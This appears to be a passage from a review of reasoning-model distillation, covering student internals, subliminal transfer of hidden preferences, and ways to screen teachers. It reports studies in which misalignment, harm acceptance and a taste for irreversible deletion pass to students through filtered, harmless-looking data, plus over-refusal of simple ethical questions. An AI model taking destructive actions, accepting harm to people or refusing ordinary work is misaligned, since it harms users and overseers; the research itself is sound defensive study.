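The pattern also held when the teacher was Intern-S1-mini, a science model from another family, so it doesn't depend on shared weights. In another experiment, Tu and colleagues added a penalty that kept the specialist close to the original model. As they raised the penalty, the chemistry specialist's score fell from 39.4 to 22.4 on its own task and rose from 30.0 to 36.1 on unrelated tasks. Its students' scores fell from 37.6 to 24.7 on the specialist's task and rose from 28.6 to 36.2 on the unrelated ones.

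A pattern of strengths belongs under answers in the table above because it shows where a student succeeds, not how. The length of the traces may explain part of the pattern. Only 8.9% of outputs from the chemistry specialist that changed all its weights contained one complete reasoning section, and those averaged 233 words, compared with 92.5% and 2,334 words for the specialist that changed selected layers. Even with the incomplete traces filtered out, a student that learns to write so little may lose ability on unrelated problems for that reason alone.

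### Inside the student

Fine-tuning gives a student only its teacher's text, so there is no strong reason to expect the two models to work the same way internally. A few researchers have still looked for signs that they do.

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) studied attention, which lets a language model draw on earlier text as it processes each new token. Some attention heads, the units that carry out attention, repeatedly focus on a few earlier sentences, often ones that set out a plan or express a doubt. The researchers located these heads in a teacher and its student, then scored each sentence by how much attention it received through them from later parts of the trace. The teacher was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1, and the student was a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Both processed the same 128 traces, all written by the teacher.

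| Measure | Maths (MATH) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of sentence scores, before distillation | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| After distillation | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Overlap of the five top sentences, before | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| After | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The overlap is the number of sentences on both lists divided by the number on at least one. A rise from 0.33 to 0.41 means the two models shared about three of their top five sentences, up from two and a half.

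Hartman and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the teacher's reliance on particular sentences. The increase in agreement is consistent across both subjects and both measures, but most of the agreement existed before training, presumably because any competent model attends to certain sentences. The experiment covers one teacher and one student, with no comparison student trained on traces from a different source, so training on any long reasoning might have produced the same increase. The student was also processing its teacher's text, so the result doesn't show what it attends to when it generates its own reasoning.

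Attention also doesn't reliably show what a model computes. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025), a study of R1's students, points out that strong attention to a passage doesn't guarantee that the output depends on it. The study tested for dependence by replacing activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer, and checking whether the answer changed. Hartman and colleagues didn't test their agreement scores this way. The scores are closer to internal computation than any text-based score, but they don't establish that the student computes anything the way the teacher does.

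Editing a student's weights gives stronger evidence of causation. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) built teachers by blending the weights of a model that reasons at length with those of a model that answers briefly. As the brief model's share grew, the teachers abruptly stopped writing long reasoning at some point. The researchers trained three students of about a billion parameters or fewer on the output of teachers from either side of that point, and stored what each student learned in a small set of added weights.

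The students of reasoning teachers shared a group of directions in their added weights that the other students mostly lacked. Removing these directions reduced words such as "wait" and "recheck" to between 0.2% and 10% of their earlier frequency, and the students wrote short, complete solutions. This happened with all nine combinations of teacher and student. In many of them, however, removing random directions of the same strength worked almost as well, so the effect is less specific to the shared directions than it first appears. Adding the shared directions at double strength to a student of a teacher that writes brief solutions made it write the reflective words early on, but it then rarely finished a solution.

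These students took on the style of a reasoning model without gaining its ability. Researchers could find the style in the weights and switch it off, yet in 41 of 54 settings the students scored lower than they had before training, partly because very small models handle long solutions poorly.

Kim and colleagues note that studies of the internals of distilled models usually compare a student with the model it was fine-tuned from, not with its teacher. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) found directions in distilled models' activations that push them towards overthinking or towards quick answers. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found that distillation brings new attention heads into use alongside those the original model already used, and that switching some of them off changes test scores. These results show that fine-tuning on traces changes how a student computes, but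 they don't establish whether the new mechanisms resemble the teacher's.

Studies that compare teacher and student directly suggest that the student often doesn't compute its answers the way the teacher does. *Distilled Circuits* (2025), which compares GPT-2 with its smaller student DistilGPT2, notes that distilled models often find other ways to approximate what the teacher does. Those are old models that don't write reasoning traces, so they are only a loose guide. *OPMD* (2026) tried to give a student its teacher's activations directly, after translating them into the student's own format. Training the translation to reproduce the activations as accurately as possible could severely disrupt the student's writing, while training it to help the student solve the task improved the student's results. The teacher's activations were therefore useful, but only in a form that suited the student's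 own way of computing.

A developer who wants a student to share the teacher's mechanism may have to train for it explicitly. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) identifies the parts of a teacher that carry out a task, matches them with parts of the student, and adds a training penalty when the matched parts behave differently. Students trained this way did better than students trained only on the teacher's outputs. The method needs the teacher's weights and a task whose mechanism researchers have already worked out, so it can't be used on closed models or, for now, on most of the long reasoning that people want to distil.

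## Habits and biases that pass to students through correct reasoning

Training on traces with only correct answers taught Lee's student models to state answers early. Anyone reading the traces could have noticed this habit, but others are much harder to spot. A teacher can change how a student behaves on subjects its traces never mention, even when every trace is correct and harmless.

### A preference hidden in numbers

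In 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave a language model, the teacher, a standing instruction to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. In a typical example from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the list starts 192, 437, 362, 144, 711, and the teacher adds 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. A filter removed any reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. The student, a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, was trained only on the remaining lists. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model.

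Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. They also found it when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step solutions to maths problems, although the strength of the effect varied by animal. Some of their teachers were misaligned, meaning prone to harmful or deceptive answers. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that their students became misaligned too, whether they trained on numbers, code or reasoning traces.

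Skills and conditional habits can pass in the same way. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers improved its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. Another teacher learned to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on number lists written by that teacher replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names. That student learned from the teacher's text and also from its token probabilities, which most developers don't have.

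### Why a shared starting model matters

The students in these experiments started from the same base model as the teacher. When Cloud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the teacher and a Qwen model as the student, the student did not acquire the teacher's preference for owls.

Their explanation concerns the first step of training. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and acquiring the preference moved the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix that gives the change in the model's outputs, on the training prompts, for a small change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. The student takes one step of gradient descent, which moves its weights in the direction that reduces the mismatch fastest. If the loss is half the squared difference and the step size is $\eta$, the student's weights change by

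$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta$$

and the overlap with the teacher's own change is

$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same two weights, and training the teacher to prefer owls raises its weights by 1 and 2. On number prompts, the output rises by 3 for each unit of the first weight and by 1 for each unit of the second, so the teacher's output is 5 higher than the student's. Training the student to match that output pushes its weights in the direction (15, 5), so both rise, as the teacher's did, even though no prompt mentioned owls.

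A student from another model family has different weights and a different $J$, and most of its mismatch with the teacher is unrelated to owls, so the overlap could be positive or negative.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the argument holds only near the shared starting point and doesn't guarantee that later steps also move towards the teacher. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, checked this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Besides its ten outputs for the digits, the network had three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it recognised 55% of real digits. Its updates pointed slightly towards better digit recognition on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed that small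 component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, the level of guessing.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, directly tested how much teacher and student language models must share for a preference to pass between them. They used versions of Pythia, a small open model, that differ in their initial random weights, the order of their training data, or both. They counted a run as a success if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

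| Student compared with teacher | Successful runs | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

So number lists can transmit a preference between unrelated models, but usually a very faint one. These models have at most about a billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

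Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations in roughly one direction, and that training on the teacher's output shifts the student's activations the same way. They say the shift doesn't carry over between model families because each family represents concepts along different directions. When they added OLMo's own direction for a trait to its activations, OLMo became worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same trait.

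The training method matters almost as much as the choice of student. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats. The student named cats 3% of the time when training updated all its weights, and 87% of the time when training updated only the smallest possible set of added weights. Updating all the weights does not reliably prevent the preference from passing to the student, because it can still pass if the dataset is large enough.

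### Maths traces and the amount of data

In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a larger dataset made a teacher's quirks show more clearly in its students. They trained students on number lists from teachers that each preferred a particular animal, and compared each student with a control trained on the same kind of data from a teacher without the preference. With 1,000 lists, the teacher's preferred animal gained more than every alternative for only 2 of 16 animals, and a student of a tiger-loving teacher might end up favouring lions. With 40,000 lists, the preferred animal gained the most in 14 of the 16 cases. Adding unique lists strengthened the effect even when the total amount of training stayed the same.

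The first-step argument may help explain this. A student that trains on sampled text receives a noisy version of the teacher's outputs, so it moves towards the teacher only on average. More samples make that average more reliable.

Dong and colleagues also used worked solutions to GSM8K problems, leaving out any that mentioned the teacher's favourite animal. With 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 solutions, that animal rose by an average of 1.87, 1.99 and 2.02 places in the student's ranking. Maths accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the control each time, so a developer who looked only at maths scores would have missed the change in preference.

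This is good evidence that reasoning traces can carry an unrelated preference, but it doesn't show that the effect grows with the number of traces, since the effect barely changed between 1,000 and 4,000. Training on these traces also didn't make the students good at maths. They answered only 15% to 20% of the questions correctly, whereas Lee's students scored above 90% on the same benchmark.

### Correct science answers from teachers that accept harm

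Tang and Yen (2026) ran a more realistic test with better controls in *Imprinting*. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios with opposite endings. In one scenario, a change carries a two percent chance of injury. The harm-avoiding version learned to hold the change until the risk was gone, while the harm-accepting version learned to treat two percent as low enough to proceed.

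Both versions did about as well as the original on knowledge tests. They differed on ManagerBench, in which a model running an operation has to choose between achieving its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The harm-avoiding teacher chose safety in 56.3% of cases and the harm-accepting teacher in 24.9%.

Tang and Yen then took 16,364 science and reasoning questions and collected answers from the original model and both altered versions. They kept a question only if every teacher, including a fourth trained on harmless formatting choices, answered it correctly at least once. Each teacher's first correct response to each question went into that teacher's dataset. The datasets therefore covered the same questions, and none contained harmful requests or refusals. The table shows the percentage of the time that students of the three teachers avoided harm on ManagerBench.

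| Student | Before training | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 | 45.6 | 31.0 | 58.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0 | 25.1 | 18.9 | 34.2 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1 | 44.7 | 28.1 | 51.5 |

The students of the two altered teachers differ by 15 to 28 points. The difference ranged from 16.7 to 27.7 points across three training runs each for Qwen and Granite, so it isn't an accident of one run. Knowledge scores did not reveal this difference. On held-out science questions, the Qwen student's score rose from 37% to between 55% and 58% with either teacher.

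Ministral and Granite avoided harm more often after training on the harm-accepting teacher's answers than they had originally, but much less often than after training on the original teacher's answers. The harm-avoiding teacher's students also gave up the goal more often when only property was at risk, so its training didn't simply make them safer. The students' willingness to comply with plainly harmful requests, such as help with a crime, didn't consistently follow the teacher's disposition.

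On-policy distillation had a similar but smaller effect. Qwen avoided harm 28.4% of the time when the harm-accepting teacher scored its attempts and 35.8% when the harm-avoiding teacher did, although it was not trained on text from either one. Askin and colleagues found that on-policy distillation transmits misalignment more strongly than fine-tuning on text, at least between models with the same starting point.

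### How a disposition crosses model families

Granite comes from IBM and Ministral from Mistral, so neither shares a starting point with Qwen3-32B. The result means a developer can't rely on switching model families to prevent transfer. It is consistent with Cloud's argument, in which a shared starting point is sufficient for transfer but not necessary.

The result is less general than the table suggests. When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with altered versions of Mistral-Small-3.2-24B as teachers, the difference between the teachers' students shrank to about 14 points for Qwen, 6 for Ministral and 0.3 for Granite. The Mistral teachers differed from each other almost as much as the Qwen teachers did, so a weaker contrast between teachers can't explain much of the drop. Whether teacher and student come from the same developer doesn't explain it either, since Ministral, Mistral's own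 small model, showed a smaller difference than Qwen.

Ordinary prose can pass more to a student than numbers can, because words have roughly the same meaning across models. Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens, positions where one teacher wrote a word that the other would not have chosen given the same preceding text. These made up about 2% of the tokens. The harm-avoiding teacher diverged on words such as "hold" and "outcome", and the harm-accepting teacher on words such as "spread". All three words also occur in the matching endings of the 22 scenarios, so the science answers may contain traces of the teachers' training that are too faint for a reader to notice. About a third of the harm-accepting teacher's uses of "how" were divergence tokens, compared with none of the harm-avoiding teacher's.

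When Tang and Yen left the divergence tokens out of the loss, the difference between students fell from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random tokens had no such effect. When another model paraphrased every answer, the difference remained in all nine combinations of paraphraser and student.

Safety training afterwards only partly helped. Preference training raised Granite's rate of avoiding harm to 65.5% if it had learned from the harm-accepting teacher and to 72.5% if it had learned from the original teacher. Fine-tuning on examples of safe replies lowered the rate below 8% for every student.

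### Better answers with less attention to the evidence

A student can also acquire a bad habit that nobody gave the teacher. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions about scientific papers, with a larger Qwen model as the teacher. To test whether a student used the paper, they changed the one fact in it that determined the answer and asked again. This test resembles the corruption tests on teachers' traces, but it alters the source document instead of the reasoning.

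They call it evidence bypass when a student keeps its original answer after the paper has changed to support another one. The bypass rate counts only questions that the student first answered correctly:

$$\text{bypass} = \frac{\text{correct at first, and unchanged after the edit}}{\text{correct at first}}$$

| Training | Correct on original paper | Correct on edited paper | Bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
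| None (original student) | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% |
| Answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% |
| Teacher's traces with correct answers | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% |

Each student answers a different set of questions correctly, so the rates are easier to compare as shares of all questions. Out of every 100 questions, the original student answered about 10 correctly and then kept the same answer after the edit. After on-policy distillation, the student did so on about 19. Ordinary accuracy rose by 3.4 points over the same training.

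Distillation probably strengthened the student's own guesses. Bypass rose by about 5 points where the original student leaned only slightly towards the answer before reading the paper, and by about 20 where it leaned strongly. The paper and the student's guess usually agree during training, so training doesn't favour relying on one over the other.

Telling the teacher which passage contained the evidence cut bypass to 14.8% and raised accuracy to 60.6%. This is more encouraging than the results of the experiments in which teachers were given the solution, perhaps because the student can find a relevant passage itself. Xu and colleagues also trained students on pairs of papers that support different answers to the same question, which recovered 54% to 66% of the accuracy lost on edited papers.

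### Changes in refusal and bias

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared reasoning models with the corresponding ordinary instruction-following models. The most striking difference was in safety under prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, where the ordinary models scored 80% and the distilled ones 20%.

Other changes were less uniform. Models fine-tuned on reasoning traces produced more toxic text than ordinary models (an average score of 41.9% vs. 17.7%). They agreed with stereotypes slightly less often under neutral prompts (4.5% vs. 4.9%), but more often under prompts that encouraged bias without naming a group (6.9% vs. 1.8%). They also declined to judge far more simple ethical questions (82.7% vs. 0.5%), so models can start refusing more often when it is useless even as they refuse less often when it matters.

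These comparisons don't include a control student trained on a different teacher's traces for the same questions, so they can't show whether the changes came from the teacher or from fine-tuning itself. In Tang and Yen's data, the effect appears to depend heavily on the student. After training on answers from the unaltered Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 48.9% of the harmful requests on one test, up from 34.1%. Granite's rate fell from 32.7% to 24.6% after training on the same answers.

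### What several teachers would change

Many datasets combine traces from several models, which should weaken any one teacher's quirks. In a version of Tang and Yen's experiment, replacing the harm-accepting teacher's responses with the original teacher's made the student more harm-avoidant without a significant loss of accuracy. But mixing doesn't always cancel a trait. Dong and colleagues gave one teacher two preferences, for an animal and a plant, and found that the preference named first in the instruction tended to hide the other in the student. When they combined data from both orders, the student showed both preferences.

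None of these experiments combined several unrelated teachers in one reasoning dataset. In such a dataset, the preference for owls would probably fade fastest, because it depends heavily on a shared starting model. A disposition like harm acceptance should weaken if the teachers differ on it and persist if they share it, which is plausible when they learned from similar data or from each other. Evidence bypass would probably survive, because the paper and the student's guess would still usually agree.

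### Why reading the dataset isn't enough

To test how much a careful reader could catch, Gisler and colleagues had GPT-4.1 nano, instructed to love dolphins, paraphrase sentences about other subjects. They kept only paraphrases that a second model judged faithful. A student trained on them chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than a control, and the increase was still 18.1 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. Only dolphins and eagles, of the five animals tested, showed large effects, so such transfer is far from certain, but nothing in the text indicated which preferences would pass to the student.

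Filtering failed with coding-style agents too. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a teacher to favour deleting things, recorded it doing safe tasks, and discarded every record that contained a word such as "delete" or "purge". When the student could investigate each case before acting, 33.9% of its runs still irreversibly destroyed something, compared with 6.4% of the original model's. An AI auditor that read the records didn't prevent this. They warn that a filter can itself leave a pattern across a dataset, which an auditor checking one record at a time will miss.

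Reading a dataset can therefore give a developer grounds to reject it, but can't establish that it is safe to train on. For the more informative checks, the developer must know which model wrote the data and be able to run it, either alongside a comparison model to find divergence tokens or to test its dispositions. If the teacher is unknown and can't be identified from the text, the developer can still train a student and test the student, but those tests find only the habits someone thought to look for. For example, a test for unexpected French that used only men's names would have missed the habit in Dubiński's student.

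## How developers compare and screen teachers before distilling

The most reliable way to judge a teacher is to train a student on its traces and test the student, but few developers can afford the traces and training for every candidate. The obvious shortcut is to pick the candidate that scores best on tests itself, and several groups have checked how well this works.

### Strong models that teach badly

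Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on solutions to the same 7,500 maths problems. They compared long, self-correcting traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Qwen reasoning model, with short solutions from an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. Separately, they compared ordinary Qwen teachers with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. The table shows average scores on five maths tests for seven of the students.

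| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better when trained on short solutions, and larger ones did better when trained on long traces. Li and colleagues call this the learnability gap. For the small students, teacher size mattered less than trace length. The smallest student lost 3.5 points with the large teacher, and more than half of that loss came from AMC, a high-school competition test with only 40 problems.

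The gap was wider for base models than for instruction-tuned ones, and narrower for a student specialised in maths, so subject knowledge probably matters as well as size. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 45.9 when trained on a mix of one long trace for every four short solutions, higher than with either kind of data alone.

These comparisons leave out how the students scored before training. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* added those scores for the Qwen students, using the same data and settings, and found that training had made most of them worse. Choosing the better teacher would therefore mostly have limited the damage. The original data also contained only problems that both teachers had solved. This isolates the quality of the reasoning, but it removes a strong teacher's other advantage, supplying correct traces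 for problems the weaker teacher can't solve.

The researchers then chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard where distillation had room to help, because teachers beat students by more than 30 points on average when both saw a few worked examples in the prompt. In the comparison of large and small teachers, training helped consistently on 11 of these tasks, and the learnability gap still appeared on 8 of the 11. In the comparison of long and short traces, the gap appeared on only 2 of 10, so it doesn't always decide which teacher is better.

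On two tasks where one teacher was much stronger than the other, the stronger one produced students that were as good or better. It also supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct traces on those tasks, and its advantage largely disappeared when the researchers kept only the problems both teachers had solved. They recommend the stronger teacher if it is much stronger and training improves the student. Each task had only about 100 test questions, and most results come from a single run.

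Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, tested this kind of advice on a wider range of teachers. They had 11 reasoning models write traces for 5,000 maths problems three times over, then trained five base models on each teacher's traces. The scores below cover eight of the teachers and four of the students, and each is an average over four maths tests.

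| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B | Llama 8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 58.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 71.8 | 22.0 | 53.4 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 55.8 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 61.9 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 61.2 | 33.0 |
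| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 40.2 | 18.2 |
| Magistral-Small | 71.0 | 68.8 | 22.8 | 52.2 | 30.6 |

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B scored 17 points higher than Mistral's Magistral-Small but was the worse teacher for all five students. Qwen3-4B-Thinking taught the three smaller Qwen students better than DeepSeek-R1 did, and the other two about equally well, though DeepSeek-R1 is more than 150 times its size. Across all 11 teachers, the rank correlation with students' scores averaged 0.23 for the teacher's own score and 0.01 for its size. Yang and colleagues cite the OpenThoughts project as also finding that stronger reasoning models don't always make better teachers.

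The advice to prefer a much stronger teacher came from comparisons of two teachers made by the same developer. It seems much less reliable when the teachers come from different companies and write in different ways.

### Teachers that share the student's origin

In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) compared teachers that shared the student's base model with teachers that didn't. One student was the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. When taught by Polaris-7B, which has the same base model, the student came close to Polaris's level in English maths, Chinese maths, and chains of problems in which later steps use earlier answers. Light-R1-14B, which has a different base model, solves more problems than Polaris but produced a much weaker student, with almost no gain on the chained problems.

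The researchers also compared the 16 next tokens to which the teacher and student each gave the highest probability. The two lists overlapped more as training went on with a same-origin teacher, but the overlap stayed flat or fell with other teachers. In one experiment, Light-R1 taught maths and Polaris taught science and instruction following. The student became worse at maths as the share of training on Light-R1's maths problems increased.

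All of this evidence comes from on-policy distillation. Nobody has shown the same pattern for fine-tuning on written traces, and Yang's results don't suggest a simple rule. The Llama student's two best teachers were a Qwen model and R1, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking was a rather poor teacher for the Qwen students. Models from the same developer are also less closely related than models built on the same base model. A shared base model has the drawback of making it easier for a teacher's hidden preferences to pass to the student.

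### Rank-Surprisal Ratio

Yang and colleagues propose judging a teacher by how the untrained student responds to its traces. For each token in a trace, they record two numbers. Surprisal is the token's term in the fine-tuning loss, the negative logarithm of its probability. Rank is the token's position when the possible next tokens run from most to least probable, so the student's top choice has rank 1. The ratio for a trace is

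$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_t \min(\text{rank}_t,\, 100)}{\sum_t \text{surprisal}_t}$$

and lower is better. The denominator grows when the trace contains text that the student probably wouldn't have written. The numerator stays small if that text was still among the student's leading alternatives. The limit of 100 keeps a few bizarre tokens from deciding the result.

Here are two invented traces of four tokens each.

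| Token | Familiar trace: probability | Rank | Less familiar trace: probability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |

The ranks in the familiar trace add up to 4 and the surprisals to 0.79, for a ratio of 5.06. In the less familiar trace, the totals are 8 and 5.99, for a ratio of 1.34. The less familiar trace is better by this measure because it gives the student more to learn, while its tokens still rank high among the student's predictions. If its third token instead had a probability of 0.0001 and a rank of 400, the totals would be 105 and 12.9, and the ratio would rise to 8.14.

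Real traces differ much less. For the student Qwen2.5-7B, five of the six teachers that Yang and colleagues list had ratios between 2.89 and 3.09, and GPT-OSS-20B had a ratio of 3.83. Across all 11 teachers and five students, the ratio had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' scores after training, compared with 0.49 for average surprisal alone. Computing the ratio from 200 traces per teacher instead of 5,000 made almost no difference.

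The researchers then tried using the ratio to pick the best two of six teachers for each student, based on 200 traces from each teacher. Students trained on data from the chosen teachers averaged 48.3, compared with 48.7 for the best possible choices and 45.7 for the two largest teachers.

The test shows little about matching a teacher to a particular student, because the ratio ranked Qwen3-30B-Thinking first for all five students. That model also had the highest maths score of the six teachers, so a developer who picked the top scorer would have chosen it too. The second choices are better evidence. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had the second-highest test score but was only the fourth or fifth best teacher for every student, and the ratio never selected it.

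### Comparing the updates that traces would cause

*In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how training on a trace would change the student. Its score, GRACE, is computed in four steps from the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, which gives the direction and size of the update the trace would cause.

1. Collect a small sample of the teacher's responses, about a sixtieth of the planned dataset.
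2. Compute the student's gradient for each response, shrink it to a manageable number of dimensions by random projection, and multiply it by the logarithm of the response's length. The last part offsets the tendency of long responses to have small average gradients. Call the result $h$.
3. Divide the responses into groups. For each group $i$, use all the other groups to build a matrix $\hat\Sigma_{-i}$ that records how common each direction is among the gradients.
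4. Average the size of the gradients, giving more weight to uncommon directions:

$$\text{GRACE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{h \in \text{group } i} h^{\top}\,\hat\Sigma_{-i}^{-1}\,h$$

where $N$ is the number of responses. A low score is better.

Suppose there are only two directions, and the other groups' gradients put 0.9 of their weight on the first and 0.1 on the second. A gradient of (1.41, 0) contributes about 2/0.9, or 2.2. A gradient of (1, 1) has the same length but contributes 1/0.9 + 1/0.1, or 11.1. A large gradient suggests that the text is far from what the student would write and, if few other gradients share its direction, that the student would have to memorise the example.

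The score needs to account for both the variety and the size of the gradients. When Panigrahi and colleagues used a student as its own teacher, its responses were close to random, so they produced more varied gradients than any other teacher's. The student trained on them reached only 4% accuracy, a problem that could be detected from the size of the gradients.

Researchers tested GRACE, a score for choosing teachers, on 15 teachers with students of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Its rank correlation with the students' scores reached 0.86. Choosing a teacher by GRACE instead of by the teacher's own accuracy improved the student's performance by up to 7.4% on GSM8K and by about 2% on MATH. GRACE also helped the researchers choose how much randomness to use when sampling from a teacher.

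GRACE did worse in Yang's experiments, with an average correlation of 0.59 and only 0.25 for the largest student. Panigrahi's teachers were mostly ordinary instruction-tuned models, while Yang's were reasoning models with long traces. Averaging the gradient over thousands of tokens may hide the few that matter. Yang and colleagues also had an interest in the result, because they were comparing GRACE with their own measure.

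### How the teacher restates the problem

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, judge teachers without any complete traces. They ask each teacher to explain in its own words what a problem is asking, and compute the untrained student's loss on the first 100 tokens of the explanation. The score for teacher $i$ is the average over the sampled problems:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}^{100}(x_j,\, y_{ij})$$

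Here $x_j$ is a problem, $y_{ij}$ is the teacher's restatement of it and $m$ is the number of problems. A low score means the student can easily predict the teacher's wording.

They tried this with six teachers and 1,000 maths problems, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each teacher's full solutions. Teachers with a lower restatement loss produced better students. The loss on the opening of the teachers' actual reasoning did not predict how good the students were.

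| Teacher | Loss on opening of its reasoning | Student's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 1.00 | 24.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.00 | 34.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 1.30 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.35 | 14.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.77 | 14.5 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 1.83 | 37.3 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is close to zero, partly because the teachers' opening tokens aren't comparable. Most teachers restate the problem first, but the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 models start solving it immediately.

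Jin and colleagues also give a more general reason. The problem fixes the content of a restatement, so the loss on it mostly reflects wording. The loss on reasoning also rises when the teacher does something the student wouldn't have thought of, such as breaking the problem down in an unusual way. Choosing the teacher with the lowest loss on reasoning would therefore favor teachers that have little new to teach the student.

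However, a restatement contains no reasoning, so a teacher that describes problems clearly and then guesses would score well. The measure is therefore only useful for comparing teachers already known to solve the problems. The evidence also comes from one student and six teachers. A difference in wording may not explain why the student trained on Qwen3.6-27B's outputs scored zero on both AIME exams. That score suggests a basic failure, such as never finishing an answer.

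### Whether the student can finish the teacher's solution

The measures so far rely on probabilities or gradients. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, instead have the student complete a teacher's correct trace. They show it the problem and the first 25% of the trace, sample four continuations and check the answers, then do the same with 50% and 75%. The share of the 12 continuations that reach the correct answer is the trace's prefix recovery:

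$$R(y) = \frac{1}{3K}\sum_{f}\sum_{k=1}^{K} V_{f,k}$$

where $K$ is 4, $f$ runs over the three fractions, and $V_{f,k}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If a student succeeds once with a quarter of the trace, twice with half and four times with three-quarters, the score is 7/12, or 58%.

The researchers used 1,000 correct traces with Qwen3 students of three sizes. Average recovery was 71.0% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 85.5% for 1.7 billion and 91.9% for 4 billion. Half the traces were hard for the smallest model. It completed 48% of its attempts on those, while the largest model completed 85%.

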